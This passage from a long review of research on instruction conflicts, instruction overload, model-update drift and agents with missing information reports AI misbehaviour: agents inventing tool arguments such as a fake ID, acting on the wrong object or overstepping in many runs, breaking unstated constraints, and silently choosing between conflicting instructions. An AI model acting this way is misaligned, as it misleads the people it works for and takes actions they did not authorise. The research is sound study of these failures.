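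These strengths improved forecasts less than the position of the instructions did. Forecasts improved in all 26 combinations when they included whether an instruction came before or after the task, but adding a strength for each source to a forecast based on order helped in only 15. Responses also varied considerably from run to run. Even a best guess based on the observed results for each set of sources and order matched only 44% to 70% of responses, so a developer who tests a conflict once learns little about what the next run will do.

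### Whether the first or last instruction wins

These studies found different effects of order within a single message. Laddha and colleagues found a strong advantage for the first instruction, while He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a later constraint. *Silent Arbitration* found that the order of roles made little difference.

The models may be part of the reason. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested lists of constraints and found that most models followed early ones more reliably, whereas Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models favoured later ones. Where the task appears in the prompt may also matter. In the email example from *ConInstruct*, the task comes first, so an added constraint can read as a correction, whereas in the test with a shared message, the task came last. When Qwen 3 received two instructions in separate messages, it followed the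 later one 17 to 29 points less often if both came before the task, which fits this explanation.

Although OpenAI's Model Spec partly favours the later instruction, both of the company's gpt-oss models followed the first of two instructions in the same message about three-quarters of the time. The hospital's developer therefore can't rely on the model to use whichever audience the program wrote last.

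### Silent choices, refusals and stalls

In all three studies of conflict, most models usually chose a side or blended the two without asking, and they rarely refused. How often they disclosed the conflict varied much more. Half of the responses in *Silent Arbitration* mentioned some tension, whereas in the two-way conflicts run by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.9% of responses that chose an instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because a prose answer about a moral dilemma has room to mention competing principles, while a tool call or a block of data has almost none. Laddha and colleagues also searched the answers for fixed keywords, which could miss some mentions, and did not read the chains of thought.

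A model that named the conflict could still act without asking. In one conflict over which tool should retrain a system, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five instructions and followed the user's, which it called the most immediate and explicit.

The gpt-oss models came closest to stalling. They took no action in 17.6% and 23.4% of usable responses, mostly because they requested missing content. In one case, the repository's configuration and a saved note gave different orders for three steps in cleaning a set of records. The larger gpt-oss model requested the records and stated that it would then follow the repository's order, without mentioning the conflict. These responses would still stop an overnight pipeline, but they are weak evidence that conflicting instructions make models stall.

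With reasoning on, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model reached the 32,768-token limit in 9% of its responses to conflicting instructions, compared with 1% for the largest. OpenAI has warned developers that contradictory prompts can waste a model's reasoning, but conflict may not be the cause here, since a small model may also reach the limit when its instructions don't conflict.

### Too many instructions

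Models can fail to follow a long list of instructions even when it is possible to follow all of them at once. Yang and colleagues tested this by putting 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements in a prompt. When a requirement appeared alone, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A few of the requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim and following other rules about its format. But compliance also fell for many requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81%, and Llama's compliance with a request to mention transport options fell by 64%.

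An average of 85% also makes a fully compliant output unlikely. If a model met each of 19 requirements independently with probability 0.85, it would meet all of them only about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹). Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews this work, describes a similar result with a longer list. Once the prompt contained 80 rules, nearly every answer from each of the five models tested broke at least one.

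The decline sometimes begins only after a certain number of instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 10 to 500 rules, each requiring a keyword, in which the performance of the strongest of 20 models held steady up to a point and then fell more sharply. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, the performance of nearly all models dropped noticeably above 15 constraints. Where the decline begins probably depends on how hard the rules are, since including a keyword is easier than keeping a consistent tone.

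As with conflicting instructions, the developer may get no warning when the model misses some. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which the model failed to follow four of eight instructions and the system reported no error. A program could detect the missed word count or the missing heading, but it would struggle to detect a missing caveat.

The effect of having many instructions is hard to separate from the effect of conflicting ones because a longer list has more chances to contain a conflict. Three instructions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. For example, a summary can't have at least 100 words, no more than five sentences, and no more than 15 words per sentence, because five 15-word sentences have only 75 words.

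*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to such "soft conflicts", because its conflict scores rose with the number of instructions. This is weak evidence on its own, since the scores count responses in which a model broke at least one of a pair of instructions. They would also rise if a model overlooked more instructions in a longer list. The paper acknowledges that the number of instructions has some effect apart from conflicts.

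*Position, Role or Label?* used a load test to try to separate the effect of conflicting instructions from the effect of having many instructions. The researchers replaced conflicting lines with non-conflicting ones of the same length, which changed the number of conflicts but not the number of instructions. They then measured how often a model acted on either side of a conflict over a tool or file.

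In prompts with eight instructions, increasing the number of conflicts from one to three lowered that share by 4 percentage points on Qwen 3, 1 on Qwen 3.5 and 9 on gpt-oss, but each result was compatible with no change. Increasing the number of instructions from two to 12, with one conflict throughout, raised the share by about 10 points on Qwen 3, lowered it by 18 on Qwen 3.5 and barely changed it on gpt-oss. Only the 18-point drop was clearly different from zero, and much of it came from one layout of 12 lines. The test used only ten sets of tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect of either the number of instructions or the number of conflicts.

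## Comparisons between versions of a chat model

Companies replace their models every few months. Even if a developer has adjusted a template to work well with one model, the replacement may respond differently to the same template when a field is blank or inputs conflict. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a page of advice for developers, recommends *pinning*, which means requesting a dated version of a model by its full name, because results can differ even between versions in the same family. Pinning only delays the change until the company retires that version.

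### Unstated requirements after an update

Yang and colleagues measured how model updates affect whether a model meets requirements that the prompt leaves out. They tested three tasks, which were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code, with 20 requirements for each. The requirements came from published prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and errors in smaller models' output.

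Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers put the requirements in a random order, then stated numbers 1 to 10 in the first prompt, 2 to 11 in the second, and so on, returning to the start of the list after number 20. Every requirement therefore appeared in ten of the 20 prompts. Because all the prompts had the same number of requirements, a requirement couldn't seem easier just because it had appeared in shorter prompts. Each model wrote 6,000 responses. A program or a judge model checked them against the stated and unstated requirements, and a human who reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with 95.6% of them.

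Leaving out a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6% on average, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of requirement. An average of 41.1% of unstated requirements were ones that models almost always met.

| Kind of requirement | Met at least 98% of the time when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |

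Some of these requirements, such as writing a product description in English, are hard to fail, so the average slightly overstates performance. The last row is the most relevant to missing inputs. A rule about what to do when the discharge letter is blank applies only to the few calls in which it is blank. Similar rules in Yang and colleagues' lists required the travel adviser to clarify an ambiguous location and the code explainer to mention any missing components in the code.

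The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o (May, August and November 2024) and three of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (3, 3.1 and 3.3). After an update, compliance with a requirement usually improved or stayed almost the same, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. Compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make product information easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

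A rate of 5.9% is low for one requirement, but a template usually relies on many. If a prompt left out ten requirements and each had an independent 5.9% chance of such a fall, the chance of at least one fall would be about 46%. For ten stated requirements, at roughly 3% each, it would be about 26%. Rates for two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, were lower but in a similar ratio, at 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

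Reading a few outputs after an update is unlikely to reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs a developer must read to discover a requirement with probability p_s:

N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

Here p_relevant is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, p_violated is how often the model then breaks it, and p_noticed is the chance that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model breaks it half the time, a developer who never misses a violation must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Blank letters are much rarer. If one call in 200 had a blank letter and the model invented a patient in half of those cases, the hospital would have to read about 1,200 summaries after each update for the same chance. It could instead run the template with a deliberately blank letter, which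 would take a few minutes.

Interest in this kind of drift goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which reported large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Critics questioned whether the study had measured a loss of ability or only a change in behavior. For instance, the June version of GPT-4 tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the study counted that code as not directly executable. A person could remove the marks, but a program that ran the output unedited would fail, so a change in behavior can damage an automated pipeline as much as a loss of ability.

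### Contradictory instructions

The advice for developers that OpenAI publishes with many of its new models is a second kind of evidence about how the models have changed. OpenAI (2025) warned in its prompting guide for GPT-5 that contradictory or vague instructions could do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random.

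OpenAI's example is a system prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids scheduling anything without the patient's explicit consent recorded in the chart. A later rule requires the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot "without contacting the patient". The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but to tell a patient with an emergency to call 911 immediately.

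OpenAI resolved the second conflict by adding that the assistant should skip the lookup in an emergency. It addressed the first by changing the rule for urgent cases so that the assistant assigns the slot after informing the patient, which OpenAI considers consistent with the consent rule. But informing a patient is not the same as recording their consent, so the two rules could still conflict if read literally. Developers will probably overlook some contradictions in their own prompts, since part of one may remain even in an example written to show how to remove them.

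OpenAI reports that several early users found contradictions in their main prompts and that removing them greatly improved GPT-5's performance, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) repeats the warning and recommends checking for conflicting instructions when the model doesn't behave as intended. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 adds that when instructions conflict, a higher reasoning setting can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches or poorer output. This partly agrees with the tests by Laddha and colleagues, in which reasoning helped models apply a stated priority but had mixed effects when no priority was stated.

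OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a different failure in GPT-6 Astra, which may pause and stop work early when a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions that an agent can load, contains unclear or conflicting guidance. The developer may never have read that file. OpenAI recommends stating that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's. It also suggests telling the model to name the file that made it pause and quote the relevant instruction. This second instruction could also help with the other models that Laddha and colleagues studied, which rarely mentioned a conflict when they chose a side.

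An update can also change the order of a prompt's parts. OpenAI's main programming interface has a separate field for instructions. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it places the contents of that field after the input, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. In tests on other models, the order of conflicting instructions often affected which one the model followed. If the hospital's instructions field named one audience and its input named another, the new order might change which audience the model wrote for.

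### Instructions inherited from older prompts

Some instructions cause trouble only because a newer model follows them more closely. The prompt for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, told models to be thorough and to get the full picture before acting. Older models needed this instruction. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 already tended to gather context, and that with the instruction it searched repeatedly on small tasks when its internal knowledge would have been enough. After Cursor's developers softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

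OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* advises developers to run their old prompts unchanged first, see where the results differ, and then change one thing at a time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI went further, telling developers to treat it as a new family of models and start with the smallest prompt that still did the job. It explained that older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed the help, and that these details can now add noise or produce mechanical answers.

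OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41% to 66% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests. OpenAI describes these ranges as only a rough indication. They also don't show how much of the gain came from removing contradictions, because leaner prompts can have fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions too.

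This advice carries a risk, because deleting an instruction turns a stated requirement into an unstated one. Yang and colleagues found that compliance with unstated requirements was more likely to fall sharply at the next update. A short prompt may therefore work better now but be less reliable after the model changes. To get both benefits, they suggest continuing to test every requirement, including those the prompt no longer mentions. The hospital could drop its instructions about tone if the new model already had the right tone, but it should keep the instruction about blank letters, because models seldom follow that kind of conditional rule unprompted.

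### Asking or assuming

OpenAI's guides do not show models asking steadily more or fewer questions from one version to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 occasionally interrupted longer tasks to ask Cursor's users for clarification or next steps. Cursor's developers reduced these interruptions by explaining in the prompt how the product worked, including that users could undo or reject changes to their code. Presumably the model asked less often because the prompt made clear that a wrong guess was easy to reverse.

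OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* includes a sample instruction not to ask the user to confirm assumptions. OpenAI later described GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent, and advised developers to specify which ambiguities the model should ask about. It also warned that repeating instructions such as "ask first" could cause needless requests for approval. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask where earlier models would have made an assumption, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may stop when the user expects it to continue.

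The sample instructions in these guides vary as much by task as by model.

| Model | Task | What the sample instruction tells the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Coding | Choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards |
| GPT-5.1 | Restaurant bookings | Ask for a missing name or time, and never guess it |
| GPT-5.1 | Coding | Go ahead with a change even if the request is somewhat ambiguous |
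| GPT-5.5 | General assistance | Ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create a real risk |
| GPT-6 | Work that needs approval | Prepare something the user can review before asking |
| GPT-6.2 | Long tasks | State reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue |

The two GPT-5.1 instructions rightly give opposite advice, because a booking requires a name and a time, whereas a programmer can inspect and reverse a change to code. Copying an instruction from one setting to another could be harmful. For example, the GPT-5 sample's justification for its rule is that the model can always adjust later. In the hospital's template, the same sentence would encourage the model to invent a letter, and nobody would be there to ask for an adjustment.

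OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a more selective approach, in which the model works out minor missing details from context and asks a specific question if the reply could affect the result. When it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and continue any work that the reply won't affect. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions.

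Asking without stopping changes the comparison between asking and guessing. In the earlier example with two equally likely audiences, guessing cost 3 minutes on average and a question with a reply cost 1, but a question without a reply stopped the run. If the model can instead ask and then fall back on a guess, the expected cost with reply probability r is

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r,

which is below 3 whenever there is any chance of a reply. This assumes that an unanswered question costs nothing and that any reply arrives before the program files the summary. A blank letter is different, because the whole summary depends on the answer and the model has nothing else to work on. The right course is still to wait or stop.

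The software also needs a way to pass on the model's question. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tells developers to add a tool for this to their application. Without one, the hospital's nightly program would treat the question as the summary. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may respond to an unclear request by proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation, which would cause the same problem.

### Weighing the guides against the measurements

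The guides cover recent models, but they describe behaviour that OpenAI intended or noticed and rarely give its frequency. A developer can't work out a failure rate from words like "may" or "occasionally". OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives figures for related faults, such as a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it doesn't report how often Astra asks a necessary question, asks a needless one or fills a gap without saying so.

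OpenAI also has a commercial interest in describing its newest model favourably. Its admissions of faults, such as a tendency to stop work early, are more credible because a company has little reason to invent them. They are also more useful to developers, who can test for each fault directly. These guides all come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how other companies' models have changed.

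Yang and colleagues, by contrast, give rates from a controlled comparison, but they tested models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4o, and most of their requirements concern the quality of an answer instead of a missing document. Their main result is still likely to apply to newer models in some form, though the rates could be quite different, because an update can change any default that the prompt doesn't fix, however capable the model is.

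OpenAI measured how often recent models failed in tests with missing charts. Failures rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which shows that a newer version can do worse.

### Whether following instructions more closely makes mistakes costlier

OpenAI's account of GPT-5 gives one reason to think that models that follow instructions more closely can have more trouble with flawed prompts. They try to satisfy every instruction, including contradictory ones that a less obedient model would sometimes ignore. Cursor's instruction to be thorough was harmless until a model followed it too closely. OpenAI also attributed part of GPT-5.2's poor result with missing charts to its obedience to prompts that allowed only an integer as the answer. Whoever wrote those prompts presumably wanted a tidy format and hadn't considered what should happen if the chart was missing.

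Following stated requirements more closely might explain some of the losses on unstated ones. Yang and colleagues note that making a product description easy to skim conflicts with some of their other formatting requirements, which included a ban on Markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. If the August version of GPT-4o followed such bans more strictly, its descriptions would have become harder to skim. This is a guess, but it fits the researchers' broader view that updates tend to improve compliance with stated requirements and can reduce compliance with unstated ones.

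There is also a good case that closer instruction-following makes these mistakes less harmful, because it lets a developer decide in advance what the model should do when information is missing. In Mohammadi's experiment, for example, a short instruction to stay within the reference material almost entirely stopped one model from making unsupported claims about questions the material didn't cover, without making it withhold answers the material supported. A hospital using such a model could add "If the letter is blank, return only the word MISSING" and have its program check for that word. The same instruction would offer much less protection with a model that follows instructions less closely.

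A more obedient model is therefore easier to use when the developer foresaw a gap and covered it in the prompt. It is probably harder to use with an old template that nobody has revised, because it will apply the template's instructions strictly in situations the writer never had in mind. The evidence is indirect, since each new version also differed from the last in ways other than how closely it followed instructions.

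Conflicting inputs are harder to prepare for than missing ones, because a developer can write one rule that covers every blank field but has to know which instructions might conflict before ranking them. Even a stated ranking does not guarantee that the model will follow it, as Laddha and colleagues' test with priority numbers showed.

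## Tests of tool calls and agents with missing information

To use a tool, an agent's model writes the tool's name and a value for each *argument*, which is an input the tool takes. The harness acts on whatever values the model writes, so filling a gap with a made-up value can cause a wrong action, whereas in a summary it produces a false sentence. If the hospital let its model fetch letters from an archive, the call might need a patient number and a date. A model without the patient number could make one up, and the archive might return another patient's letter.

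### A call with a missing argument

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on requests to a phone assistant, many of which left out something the tool needed. In one conversation, the user asked how many airline points they had. The assistant asked for the passenger's name and ID number, and the user gave only the name Bob. The model then called the tool with the ID "123456789". In another, the user wrote "Help me find a mail", and the model searched for the keyword "mail" and limited the results to ten.

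Both inventions broke a direct instruction in the prompt, which told the models never to ask for missing values and to leave an empty string for anything the user hadn't mentioned. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have asked, but it does show how often they filled in an argument that should have stayed empty. In the first turn, when information was still missing, the error rate for such arguments was about 9% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for the small model Ministral-8B. By the last turn, when the user had supplied everything, it was about 7% for the first two and 18% for Ministral.

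If the model leaves a missing argument empty, an ordinary program can compare the call with the tool's definition, find the empty argument and ask for it. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write a partial call at every turn for such a program to check, and another copy to work out its own questions. The first succeeded in 84% of 100 test conversations and the second in 68%. The program can't catch an invented value such as "123456789", because it looks like any other ID.

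### What the leaderboard scores leave out

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes 800 multi-turn conversations. In 200 of them, the user leaves out an argument that a tool call needs. Models score much lower on these than on ordinary conversations. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, lists Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct at 58.5% on ordinary conversations and 35% on those with a missing argument, and Qwen3-32B at 50.5% and 30.5%.

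The drop does not measure how often models guess. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), the scoring program skips the turn in which the parameter is missing and decides the result on the other turns, so a model gets no credit for asking at that point and no direct penalty for guessing.

The same paper scored the skipped turns for seven models, using 223 pairs of complete and incomplete turns in which the correct call would have changed something. GPT-5.4 had the best combined result, making the call on 83.4% of the complete turns and withholding it on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its official score on the 800 conversations was 34.0%, lower than those of open models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A developer who chose a model by the official score could easily pick one that guesses more often.

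Small differences between official scores mean little. When *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reran open models under conditions that turned out to make no difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed.

### Agents without a goal, context or constraints

An agent can often look for a missing fact before it has to ask or guess. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and each of the other six had an ambiguous or missing goal, context (the job's inputs and practical details) or set of constraints (limits on what the agent may open or change). Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied.

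In the complete version of one task, the agent had to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with the goal missing named the file but not what to do with it. A run succeeded only if it completed the original task and met all the original constraints, including any missing from the altered request.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Agent asked | Estimated success with a reply |
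|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

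Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish. Those without clear context also failed to finish and used the most tokens, averaging about 67,000 more per run than with complete information. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

With the constraints missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete information, but every finished run broke a rule. This exaggerates how badly the agents judged the situation. In the complete version of the meeting task, the request banned the agent from opening protected profiles and validation material. The altered version dropped the ban and also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that followed this instruction failed the check. The result is still worrying for anyone who monitors only whether jobs finish, because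 the runs with missing constraints had the highest completion rate.

### How much a reply could recover

Since nobody replied in these runs, the researchers estimated what a reply would have been worth. They gave each run the score

(1 − C)J + CF,

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, C is 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if it didn't, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. A run without a question keeps its own result. A run with a question gets the result that complete information would have produced on average. If an agent asked and failed, but the same system succeeded in two of its three complete runs, the run scores 2/3.

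On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises by 24.1 percentage points and success with missing constraints by 3.2. These gains can be worked backwards into rates of asking. If every run with a question had otherwise failed, and if F were always the overall 76.5%, the rates would be

24.1 / 76.5 ≈ 32% and 3.2 / 76.5 ≈ 4%.

The recorded rates were 31.8% and 4.9%. The second estimate is low because agents that asked about constraints tended to do so on tasks where F was lower, averaging 64.8%. Using that average, 3.2 / 64.8 gives 4.9%. The first estimate is nearly exact partly by luck, because a few runs with a question succeeded anyway while F for the rest was above average.

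So the gain for constraints was small mostly because agents seldom asked about them. Missing constraints are easier to overlook than a missing goal, because the request still seems complete, whereas an agent without a goal has nothing to do.

Without a reply, agents succeeded half as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. By this estimate, they would have succeeded slightly more often with a missing goal if they had received a reply, because they asked more than twice as often in that case. A vague goal is therefore better than none for an unattended job, but may be worse when someone is there to answer.

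These figures are probably too optimistic. They are calculated as if any question, however narrow, brings back all the missing information, and they don't count rules the agent broke before it asked.

### Guessing which object to change

The danger of a guess depends on what the agent can change. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 maintenance jobs on simulated software systems, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each job came in 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in how far a mistake would spread. The system stayed the same across wordings, and a program checked what the agent had changed. The agents worked without anyone confirming their commands.

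Vague targets reduced accuracy the most. When the request named the target in full, the agents did exactly the right thing in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. The agents still acted in about 60% of the runs with vague targets, compared with 71% when the target was clear.

Agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

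Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would be more serious, in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. A sensible rule for asking requires weighing the expected loss from a wrong guess, so agents following one should have held back more often on shared or live systems. The test used only two levels of wording, and the difference may have been too slight to affect behavior, but none of the five combinations of model and harness responded much to it.

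The agent asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but the rate didn't rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas an unclear action gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

### Whether asking depends on the model or the harness

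In *AM-Bench*, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, but only because of one harness, NullClaw. Averaged over the six altered versions, the rate ranged from 8.5% to 26.6% across harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 points) and from 6.8% to 18.2% across models (standard deviation 3.9 points). Without NullClaw, the standard deviation was 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models.

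DeepSeek V4 Pro asked more often in NullClaw than in another harness, OpenClaw (47.3% of runs versus 3.0%), but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5% versus 19.4%).

Ji and colleagues conclude the opposite from their own runs, that asking depends mainly on the model. Their comparison is smaller. They ran two models in two harnesses each and a third model in one.

| Harness and model | Did exactly the right thing | Overstepped | Asked | Stopped without a question |
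|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

Among models run in the OpenCode harness, the rate of asking ranged from 1.7% to 38.3%, which supports their view. The results for Codex-5.1-mini don't support it, because that model asked three times as often when it was moved to OpenAI's own Codex harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions, but they didn't test this.

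Together, the two studies suggest that neither part alone determines whether a model asks. A developer who changes either one should remeasure how often the model asks. Success alone is also a poor guide, since DeepSeek V4 both did the right thing most often and overstepped most often because it nearly always acted.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for asking the user a question. Another model, which had the missing information, played the user and answered only questions about that information. The researchers made 285 incomplete tasks by taking tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleting one or two pieces of information from each task. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see which deletions made a difference. The table gives figures for three of the five models on two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (jobs that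 need several tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Success without and with the tool | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Success without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
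| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, every model recovered a good part of what it had lost. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% on the complete tasks to 47% and climbed back to 78% with the tool. (The 100% is partly a product of selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus and two other models could do.)

These rates of asking are far higher than those in *AM-Bench*, probably in part because of the dedicated tool. The tool can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had it for code repair and hardly used it. An agent that repairs code can read the repository, so it may have found some answers there, or acted as if it had.

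How a detail is removed may matter too. Pu and colleagues also report that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it entirely sometimes prompted them to ask. *AM-Bench* suggests a similar pattern for goals. A template that inserts "the document" when a letter is missing might therefore hide a gap that a blank field would have exposed.

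Agents also ask fewer questions when the user seems busy. In 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy user whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The average gain in progress fell from 25.6 points to 16.7, so the gain per question was larger with the busy user. Pu and colleagues did not test a prompt saying that nobody would reply, which is the hospital's situation overnight.

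All of these models are from 2025. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%, although users left out requirements mostly in these tasks.

### Asking for the fact that matters

Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. *Asking but Missing* (2026) found that when models turn a request into a database query, most of their questions confirm or correct an assumption they have already made.

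Even a question about missing information may be useless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test built around this problem. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records. An *operator*, played by a person or a model, has several facts that are in neither. Because the tasks are optimisation problems, a solver can calculate how much each fact matters.

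The researchers give every plan a loss. It is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that can't work, and otherwise the proportion by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a fact is then its *regret*,

regret = minₓ max{loss of plan x if the fact is false, loss of plan x if the fact is true}.

The regret for a missing fact is the loss that even the safest plan could lead to if the agent doesn't know that fact. Suppose a van's shortest route is 100 km if it can return at 11:40, and 120 km if it has to be back by 10:00. The 100 km route fails completely if the earlier deadline applies. The 120 km route works in both cases and is at most 20% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.2. If a second van also has a new deadline, but its best route already meets it, the regret for that fact is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask.

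A missing fact can change the outcome and still not be worth asking about, if the best choice stays the same. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but didn't change the best recipe, whereas using the true price of maltose did change it.

Tang, Fan and colleagues paired many of the decisive facts with *twins*, facts of the same form that don't affect the best plan. An agent that understands its problem should ask about the decisive facts more often than about their twins.

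| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that couldn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that asked regularly learned decisive facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than their twins. This difference disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from facts the agents hadn't learned.

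The test is harder than an ordinary conversation because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Are there any other constraints?" gets no information, though a helpful colleague would probably answer. The rule is needed to stop an agent from collecting everything with one question, but it makes the frequency of unworkable plans overstate how often the same agents would fail with a cooperative person.

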